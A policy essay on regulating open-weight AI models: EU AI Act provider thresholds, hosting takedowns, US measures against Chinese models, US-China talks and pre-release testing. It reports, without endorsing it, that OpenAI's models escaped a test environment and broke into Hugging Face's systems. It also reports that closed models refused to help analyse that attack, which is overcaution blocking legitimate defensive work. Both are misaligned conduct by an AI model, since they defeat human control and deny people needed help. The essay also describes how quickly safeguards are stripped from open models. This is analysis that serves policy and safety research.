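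The same guidelines set the point at which a downstream modifier becomes a provider. The modifier's further training has to use more than a third of the computation that went into the original model:

modification > original training ÷ 3

The table applies this to a hobbyist and a company. The figure for Llama 3 assumes 15 trillion training tokens, roughly what Meta reported.

| | Hobbyist | Company |
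|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | DeepSeek V3, 671 billion weights |
| Original training | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| One-third of that | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training | 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Becomes a provider? | No | Yes |

The hobbyist would have to do about 500,000 times as much training to become a provider. The company's run would take 1,000 H100 chips about two weeks. The company would be responsible only for its own changes, so it would summarise the data it had added and DeepSeek would answer for the rest. If a modifier cannot find out how much computation the original model took, the guidelines instead set a fixed limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one with systemic risk.

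The Commission expected few modifiers to reach the limit at first. The limit is based on computation, and some dangerous changes need very little of it. The hobbyist could strip the safeguards from Llama 3 and publish the result without becoming a provider. A company could do the same with DeepSeek V3 if it stopped its training run at 9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Only some of these rules apply so far. In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the dates of those for general-purpose models.

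| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report exploited flaws under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2027 | AI Act duties for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act, including stewards' duties |

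The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide sales, whichever is higher. It can also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but a company that has published the weights can do this only for its own copies.

Regulators also need someone to contact. Providers outside the EU normally have to appoint a representative inside it, but providers of open models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. A foreign hobbyist who somehow crossed the limit could therefore be a provider with no representative there.

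### What a hosting site can remove

The EU's Digital Services Act requires sites such as Hugging Face to let anyone report illegal material, and a host that ignores a well-founded report can become liable for the material. When a host removes something, it has to give the uploader its reasons. The Act doesn't allow governments to make a host search everything it stores.

The 1998 American act that the film studios used against DeCSS also has a procedure for removing files that infringe copyright. The copyright owner tells the host which file to remove, and the host takes it down promptly. If the uploader objects, the host restores the file after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner has sued. Meta sent such notices in March 2023, after someone leaked its first Llama model, which it had given only to approved researchers. GitHub took down a program for downloading the leaked files, but the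 files stayed available through file-sharing networks.

These procedures work only for unlawful material. A model that could help with a cyberattack is generally legal in both places, so the host decides under its own rules whether to remove it. Anyone can flag a model on its Hugging Face page. Staff then review it and may ask the uploader for changes, add a warning, restrict access, disable the model or suspend the account.

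Hugging Face took several of these steps in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had fine-tuned an open model with 6 billion weights on more than three years of posts from a message board notorious for racist abuse. He let the model post on the board and then uploaded it as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face at first kept the model up but turned off the feature that let people try it in a browser. As criticism grew, it also disabled downloads. By then people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies kept circulating elsewhere.

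A law could make hosts remove particular models, but the hosts would still have to recognise those models. A short fingerprint computed from a file's contents identifies exact copies. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so a list of banned files would miss every fine-tuned version. Hosts could instead compare the models' weights, as Nex-AGI did when it challenged Rio de Janeiro's model. They would then have to decide how much of a banned model a blend of models may contain.

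### Companies that run models for others

Cloud companies sell access to open models in two ways. A company can run the model itself, so that customers send text and get text back, and it can then log requests, refuse dangerous ones and close accounts. Or it can rent out machines on which customers load whatever they like. It then knows who is paying and how many chips they are using, but usually not which model is running.

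The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* lists Amazon, Microsoft, and the specialist firms Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can offer Chinese open models. Because they can all offer the same models, competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Demand is strong, with Chinese models handling about 61 percent of the text that passed through OpenRouter in mid-2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

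Users of the largest models depend most on the companies that host them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.56 terabytes even when compressed to about 4.5 bits each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the weights alone takes 20 chips, worth about $600,000 at 2025 prices. Moonshot used this dependence when it wrote K3's licence, which lets individuals run the model for free but asks large hosts to sign a contract, because there are few enough of them to identify and they have enough money to be worth suing.

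A government could use the same dependence. If Washington ordered American clouds to stop offering K3, most would probably obey within days, as the companies around Tornado Cash did. Customers who rented plain machines could still load the model unless the clouds began inspecting those machines. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American clouds verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was aimed at training, and customers who only run a finished model need far fewer chips and would attract less attention. Foreign hosts could also keep selling access to Americans.

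### Washington and the Chinese models

Moonshot's announcement of K3 on 16 July 2026 started a political fight over these possibilities. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 and of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and adding Moonshot to the Commerce Department's Entity List were "on the table". Moonshot had already denied such accusations, and several AI researchers doubted that Fable had been public long enough for distillation on that scale. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July anyway.

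According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), by September the administration was reportedly also considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Each measure would affect different people.

| Measure | Position by November 2026 | What it would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry for Moonshot | Threatened | Sales of chips and other controlled items to Moonshot | Downloads from Moonshot |
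| Sanctions on Moonshot | Threatened | American payments to Moonshot and contracts with it | Copies people already have |
| Liability for hosting | Reportedly considered | Easy access through American sites and clouds | Private machines and foreign hosts |
| Compulsory disclosure | Under discussion | Some business use, through embarrassment | Private users |
| Government purchasing rules | In force for some models | Use on official systems | Everyone else |

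The Entity List has already failed once to stop Americans from downloading a listed company's model. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to the list in January 2025. Z.ai later released GLM-5.2, which Americans could download freely and which Nvidia put in its own catalogue. The listing makes it harder for Z.ai to obtain American chips, but it doesn't forbid anyone to download the company's free models.

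Sanctions would do more against K3 than against GLM-5.2. A large American host needs a contract with Moonshot to resell access to K3, and sanctions would make that contract illegal. The MIT licence on GLM-5.2 lets a host offer the model without dealing with Z.ai.

Sanctions on downloads might also be unlawful. Since 1988, Congress has barred presidents from using emergency economic powers to block trade in information such as books and films. In 2020, judges relied partly on this exemption when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. No court has decided whether model weights count as information under this exemption. Sharma thinks an outright ban on downloads may not be lawful, and points out that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchases. In December 2025, for example, Congress ordered the Pentagon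 to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

Congress could make hosts liable by law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. That law threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines of $5,000 per user. When it took effect in January 2025, Apple and Google removed the app, and they restored it the next month after the administration assured them it would not enforce the law. Hosts would probably drop Chinese models just as fast. But people with a copy of K3 could keep using it without Moonshot's servers, whereas TikTok users needed its owner's. Hosts would also have to sort through modified versions of the models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* counts more than 200,000 for Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

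American companies that use Chinese models would be easier to pressure than the developers who modify them. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, described a plan to make companies such as Airbnb publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Airbnb replied that it mostly uses American models and runs its few Chinese ones through approved American providers. Two US House committee chairmen had opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. By mid-November, officials had not punished any Chinese AI company over distillation.

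### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations signed an open letter to Washington, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to deal with unlawful distillation through narrower laws. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, the copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 names, not including Anthropic's.

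Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run downloaded models, Meta and Mistral publish weights, and the venture capital firms on the list back start-ups that want cheap models. Two days before the letter, nearly 200 start-up founders and companies had written to the administration with the same request. In a survey they cited, almost half of the founders who answered used open-weight models in their products.

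The signatories also include most of the intermediaries that a government would want to hold answerable. Hugging Face and GitHub signed, as did Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Together AI, which run models for customers. So did the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, and two organisers of training networks, Prime Intellect and Nous Research. The letter contains no obligations, but these organisations could just as easily sign an agreement that does.

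### A ban on models that fail a test

The US government could also restrict particular dangerous models, wherever they come from. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the philosopher and technology-policy scholar Mark MacCarthy (2026) objects that the administration's voluntary safety review leaves out open models. He opposes banning open models as a class, but he thinks a compulsory review would be ineffective unless the government could ban models that failed it. He thinks the government could enforce such a ban through hosting sites and cloud providers.

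Critics reply that once weights are public, a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that if governments banned guns, only outlaws would have them. Governments ban guns anyway, along with child pornography and copyright infringement, although some people break these laws. Ordinary companies would avoid a banned model, and criminals would have to look for it. MacCarthy concedes that American law does not easily reach hosts and users abroad. He wants the United States to cooperate with China on this problem, and to gain leverage by making safety compliance a condition of offering any model on the American market.

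MacCarthy assumes that a bad actor needs Hugging Face to get a dangerous model or a cloud company to run it. That is roughly true of K3, which needs 20 H100s, more than most people have at home, but not of models small enough for a home computer. The first models to fail a test would probably be large ones, so a ban would work best at first and weaken as smaller models caught up.

At least two weeks before MacCarthy wrote, the lawyer and venture capitalist JP Schnapper-Casteras argued against proposals to ban Chinese models in an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He wants regulators and prosecutors to concentrate on "conduct, not code". They could prosecute people who open fraudulent accounts or steal trade secrets, deny chips to prohibited companies, and decline to buy particular products for the government. He asks what a ban would mean for an American company running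 a Chinese model on its own servers, a model that an American start-up had improved, or a modified version hosted in Europe.

These questions matter less for MacCarthy's proposal, because a failed test concerns the abilities of one model, whatever country it comes from. Modified versions would still be a problem, because somebody would have to test them too. Schnapper-Casteras also points out that earlier campaigns against encryption and Bitcoin did not end in outright American bans. That is correct, but the export rules of the 1990s kept strong encryption out of most ordinary products abroad for several years.

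Prosecuting people who misuse a model works well if the police can find the offender and the damage is limited, as with most fraud. It is less useful against a pseudonymous attacker abroad, and it comes too late if someone has released a dangerous virus. Banning the model would act earlier, but it would also take the model away from people who had done nothing wrong.

Export controls are another way to act before anyone does harm. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that they can help, but only if officials apply them to the supply of computing power and to services that help users customise models (his analysis is summarised in *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, from the newsletter Dog Shirt Daily). He sees legal and practical obstacles to controlling the weights. A chip seller or a company that fine-tunes models for clients can identify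 its customers and turn them away. Someone who fine-tunes a small model at home buys no such service, so these controls would mostly affect organisations with large projects.

### Why open developers refuse control

Supporters of open models also argue that the models should be free of any outside control. The signatories of the July letter admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

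Independence from a few companies is the benefit they can show most easily. A business that rents a closed model can lose it overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June. At that month's G7 summit, President Macron of France warned Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. A business with its own copy of GLM-5.2 faces no such risk for that model, but it still depends on somebody for the next one. Sharma argues that Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone networks, gained its power because every customer had to return to it, and that Chinese AI companies could do the same. For now, she thinks, users can switch to another model fairly easily. Testing a model before release would not take away this independence, since users could still keep any model that passed.

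Open developers also value scrutiny by outsiders. A closed model can fail in ways that only its owner sees, but anyone can test an open one without permission, as government institutes in Britain and the United States did with GLM-5.2. According to the Manhattan Institute, independent tests have found Chinese open models far easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than American ones. Finding that weakness did not fix the copies in use, and developers kept choosing the models for their price. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also disputes the letter's claim that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

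Of the supporters' reasons, defence had the most recent evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted AI help to analyse the attack, but the leading American closed models refused to process the data because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used a Chinese open model on its own machines. Companies with closed models could reduce this problem by giving vetted defenders versions that refuse less, but small organisations and foreigners might not pass the vetting.

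Attackers can download the same models, and GLM-5.3 has already turned Firefox patches into working attacks. Amodei sees a greater imbalance in biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even in the best case. The argument from defence is therefore stronger for cyberattacks, where defenders can install a patch within days, than for pandemics.

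Some supporters of open models doubt that they add much danger. In 2023, a group led by Stanford researchers proposed that regulators look at "marginal risk", the harm that an open release adds to what people can already do with closed models and a web search. The group found limited evidence of added harm and advised against blanket restrictions, though it accepted controls at later points in the supply chain. The comparison is still sensible, but models have improved a great deal since then, so a current answer would need tests of current models.

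Amodei agrees that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not stop terrorists or criminals, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. His company, Anthropic, sells closed models and would gain from a ban on its open competitors, which makes his opposition to one more credible. But his own proposals would add little burden for Anthropic, which already tests its models.

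A compulsory test would amount to a licence to publish, which raises the question that Daniel Bernstein's encryption case left open. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. Small developers might not be able to afford the tests or a court challenge to a refusal. Amodei welcomes proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, including models from start-ups and universities. Most people who modify models would then not need permission, even to strip the safeguards from an exempt model.

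## What have states agreed about open models, and what could they agree before release?

Governments that want to test a model before anyone can copy it have to act while a single company still holds the weights. At that stage the company's board decides whether to publish the model, change it or wait, and its home state can overrule the board. Once the weights are public, governments can only pursue copies one at a time. Only about ten companies publish strong open models, and nearly all of them are Chinese or American, so an agreement among a few governments would cover most releases.

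States may have only days to act before a developer publishes a new model's files. Z.ai sold access to GLM-5.2 for three days before it posted the files. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 eleven days before publishing it, and American officials threatened sanctions during that time. The United States could not order Moonshot to wait, while China could have but had not promised anyone that it would.

### What ministers agreed in Chengdu

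Four days before K3's weights appeared, ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) met in Chengdu, China. APEC has 21 members, including the United States and China. The ministers adopted a statement on 23 July 2026 (APEC, 2026). One of its 18 paragraphs is about open source, and in it they encourage members to support open-source models that have "strong security assurance through development and deployment".

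Li Lecheng, the Chinese minister who chaired the meeting, said this was the first APEC statement on AI in which ministers agreed to cooperate on open source, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, told the newspaper that the phrase about security suits governments that hesitate over open models but want to test and use them.

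The ministers did not say what counts as strong assurance or who should judge it. A government could read "development" as a reason to test models before release, but the text does not require anyone to test, delay or withhold a model. It mostly encourages members to share information voluntarily and acknowledges that they have different AI policies. The term "open-source models" is also loose, because a strict definition would exclude most of the models at issue, which are only open-weight.

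The same paragraph encourages governments to cooperate with "open-source communities" but doesn't suggest whom to contact. The next day, a separate APEC forum repeated the security clause almost word for word in APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), but left out the clause about communities.

APEC's leaders went no further when they met in Shenzhen in November. Their 23-point text only commends APEC's efforts to advance discussion of AI, according to ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026), which adds that APEC cannot make binding decisions.

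### China's new organisation and its rules at home

China has also promoted its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping presented the idea to APEC's leaders that autumn (Business Recorder, 2025). The organisation has since been established in Shanghai. A standing body with members and regular meetings could in principle write rules for releasing models, which an annual summit cannot easily do.

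Such rules would have little effect on American companies unless the United States joined. That looks unlikely, because President Trump has said the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rules that covered only Chinese companies would still reach most of the strongest open models, but Beijing can impose such rules by itself.

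China already checks some AI systems before launch. Since 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to register them and pass a security assessment, which mainly concerns content the government considers unacceptable. Under a 2024 technical document, companies are to check samples of at least 1,000 answers and accept no more than one bad answer in ten. The 2023 rules do not apply to developers who offer no service to the public in mainland China, so they may not cover a company that only posts weights for others to download.

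China's internet regulator urged developers of open models in 2025 to look harder for security flaws, and a government-linked think tank tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. Chinese standards bodies have also been drafting standards for releasing open models. Most national standards in China are recommendations, so a draft restrains a company only if a regulator or an important customer later insists on it. The 2024 document became important in this way when officials used it to decide which chatbots to approve.

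### Why the American tests leave open models out

Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 setting up a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. According to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, officials told American AI companies at a closed White House meeting on 4 August that the programme would not cover open-weight models, including those of their Chinese rivals (The Straits Times, *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*).

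Officials' public remarks suggest why. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Technology companies had also objected to restrictions on open models that other officials were considering, most visibly in their open letter of 24 July.

The exemption matters less in practice than it seems to, because the programme is optional and a Chinese company would hardly have volunteered a model for inspection by the American government. The government's testing centre, CAISI, can still download and examine an open model, as it did with GLM-5.2, but only after publication, when it can do no more than warn people about a bad result. The exemption therefore matters most for American companies that publish weights, such as OpenAI and Nvidia, because they might have agreed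 to a test before release.

It also makes an international agreement harder to reach. A government that does not ask its own companies to submit open models for testing is in a weak position to ask another government to do so. According to the same sources, the framework may also stay private, and other countries cannot copy or match rules they have not seen.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI at three summits in 2026. Before the first, in Beijing in May, American media reported that the misuse of open-source tools by people outside governments was one of three AI topics on the agenda, though neither government confirmed this. In September, at the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents and to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the Trump administration's preferred term for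 AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

On 10 November, a week before the third summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If that exchange included open models, it would be a first step towards an agreement about releases.

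After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using and said the remedy was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Four days before he spoke, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

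No written statement from the talks includes the understanding on military AI, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would check compliance. The November talks produced no public commitment on open models. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

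### Models that both sides can inspect

Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open models are a good place for the two countries to start. Governments that distrust each other need a way to check each other's promises. A closed model can be examined only with its owner's permission, but anyone can download an open model and test it, so neither government would have to take the other's word or build special equipment.

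Loke and Casper also think the two countries want similar things. Both governments treat open models as a source of growth, and a serious incident involving one could turn the public in both countries against open models. Neither government can keep out the other's models. China blocks Hugging Face, yet 41 percent of the models downloaded from the site come from Chinese companies.

They propose starting with a working group rather than a treaty. Technical and policy experts, advised by the main developers, would meet regularly and might later write shared standards for high-risk open models. They acknowledge that China values open models partly because these models soften the effect of American chip controls, and that either side might be tempted to use safety standards against the other's companies.

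An inspector who has a model's weights can measure what the model can do, how easily its safeguards can be removed, and what it can do after further training. The inspector still cannot see the training data or how much computation the developer used, and may miss an ability that nobody thought to test or a hidden behaviour that only a particular prompt triggers. The larger difficulty is that inspecting published weights can start only after release, when the developer can no longer act on the result.

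A developer could instead give the other country's inspectors the weights a few weeks early. The developer of an open model would give up less by doing this than the developer of a closed one, since it plans to publish the weights anyway. But the arrangement doesn't work for the models that matter most, because if a model fails the test, its developer has already given a rival government something too dangerous to publish. Inspectors could test the model on the developer's own machines instead, but then they would have to trust that it was the same model the developer planned to release.

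### Checking a promise after the fact

Governments could get round this problem by testing before release and verifying afterwards. The method uses the same file fingerprints that let a hosting site recognise exact copies:

1. The developer's own government tests the finished model and records the results.
2. It sends the results and the fingerprint to the other government, but not the weights. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model.
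3. The developer publishes the model.
4. The other government checks that the public files match the fingerprint, repeats the tests and compares the results.

A developer that skipped the tests would be easy to catch because its model would have no fingerprint on record. A government that reported false results would be caught within days of the model's publication. That would be too late to stop that release, but the two governments will deal with each other again over the next model, and a state, unlike a pseudonymous developer, cannot return under another name.

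The governments would have to allow for chance, since a model does not give the same answers every time. If a model solves about half the tasks in a 200-task test, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 10 percentage points between two honest runs. With 2,000 tasks, the gap falls to about 3 points. A cheating government could hide a small difference within that margin, but it could hardly pass off a model with expert skill in making weapons as a harmless one.

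This arrangement checks whether governments report honestly, but it does not settle what they should do about a model that fails. An agreement would have to decide that in advance.

### What an agreement could require

| Requirement | What it achieves | What another state can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | A warning while the company can still stop | The results, once the model is public |
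| Delay | Time to repair weak points | The date of publication |
| Staged access | Early use by trusted people | Whether the weights appeared too soon |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | A model that lacks certain knowledge | What the model knows, but not what its developer removed |

Some of these steps have a precedent. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language models since 2019 to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that nobody can take back published weights. OpenAI's researchers then trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, because they expected that others might try. The retrained model was still less capable in those fields than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold and had judged to be below its own danger threshold. It may have been slightly more capable than other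 open models in biology. OpenAI released both open-weight models in August.

That is the right kind of test for an open model, because a test of the released version alone covers only unmodified copies, with their safeguards intact. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what counted as passing. Outside experts commented on the method, though OpenAI did not need their approval.

Delaying an open model's release would help defenders, even if software makers had a model such as GLM-5.3 only a few weeks before attackers did. But if the best open models are about four months behind the closed ones, a compulsory three-month wait would put them about seven months behind. That would hurt developers who depend on open models and businesses that chose them to avoid relying on a single supplier.

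Under staged access, the developer first runs the model on its own machines for selected customers, watches for trouble, and posts the weights later if nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model of the same size as the largest version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Training a leading model now costs far more than two graduates could raise, but another company could still publish a comparable model during the delay.

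### How long safeguards last

The developer of an open model usually adds safeguards at the end of training by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. Someone who wants to remove these refusals can do so quickly. In 2024 a researcher at Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous uses of AI, used a single graphics processor to strip them from the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 in one minute and from the 70-billion-weight version in 30 minutes.

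Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. One group reported in 2024 that its method withstood 5,000 steps of further training designed to defeat it. Later that year another group repeated the tests and found that small changes in the procedure could overcome such defences. For one defence, changing the random order of the training examples was sometimes enough. A government that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have been wrong, so testing before release should include attacks by people who did not design the safeguard.

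A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In 2025 a team that included Casper trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which the team had removed material related to biological weapons. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation of the whole training run. The models trained on filtered text did much worse than the others on tests related to biological weapons and equally well on unrelated tests.

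The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models showed substantial resistance even after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text on the subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. By the formula used earlier for training runs, that much further training takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty would require approval only at a level some 800 times higher, so the protection has to come from the knowledge the released model lacks.

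The experiment has limits that matter for an agreement. The models were small, and a much larger one might infer some of what its developer had filtered out. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example from a search engine. Filtering suits biology, where the dangerous material is fairly distinct, much better than cyberattacks, where an attacker needs many of the same skills as an ordinary programmer.

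An agreement to filter training data also has to bind the developer before training begins, whereas tests and delays can wait until the model is finished. Removing knowledge from a trained model is expensive, so a government that waited until release to ask for filtering would in effect be asking the company to train the model again.

### The gains from publishing first

A company that agrees to wait risks losing developers to one that does not. Suppose two companies have equally good open models ready. Over the next year, a company gets one point for each month in which only its model is published, and half a point for each month in which both are. Under an agreement, both would wait three months before publishing.

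| Company's choice | Its gain if the rival waits | Its gain if the rival publishes now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait three months | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Publish now | 7.5 | 6 |

A company now gains more by publishing than by waiting, whatever its rival does. The extra gain is 3 if the rival keeps its promise to wait and 1.5 if the rival publishes. A fine of 2 would therefore deter a company whose rival publishes, but not one whose rival waits. The example leaves out the harm that waiting prevents, most of which falls on people outside both companies.

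The advantage of being first is hard to measure. The most popular base for modified models has changed twice since late 2023, so a company that waits can lose its place within a year or two. But this turnover also means a lead does not last, which makes breaking an agreement a little less attractive.

Governments have their own reasons to want early releases. A Singaporean programme developed SEA-LION, a family of language models for South-East Asian languages, and its main model is built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). That model runs a chatbot on a learning platform for the region. Singapore did not need an agreement with Beijing to use Qwen, but the programme now has a reason to look to Alibaba for its next base model. China's industry ministry says that people have downloaded the country's open models more than 10 billion times, according to *Participants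 stress need to ensure tech dividends benefit all Asia-Pacific economies* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Lambert and Brand counted about 2 billion downloads worldwide for all the models they tracked, so the ministry must be counting more broadly. Either figure helps to explain why Chinese officials would be reluctant to slow releases unless their rivals did too.

Some companies, including Alibaba and Meta, already hold back some of their best models, while others, such as Z.ai and Moonshot, still publish theirs. A company would give up very little under an agreement that covered a model it meant to keep closed anyway. The companies that still publish would give up more, because each time a competitor closes its best model, they stand to gain the developers who need a new model to build on.

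Governments could reduce the fear of falling behind by adding a matching clause. Companies would have to test and wait before release only while no equally capable model was public. A company would lose little by signing, since it could publish as soon as a competitor did. But a single release would end the restriction for every company's models of that capability. If three governments each had an independent 5 percent chance a year of allowing such a release, the chance of at least one within three years would be about 37 percent.
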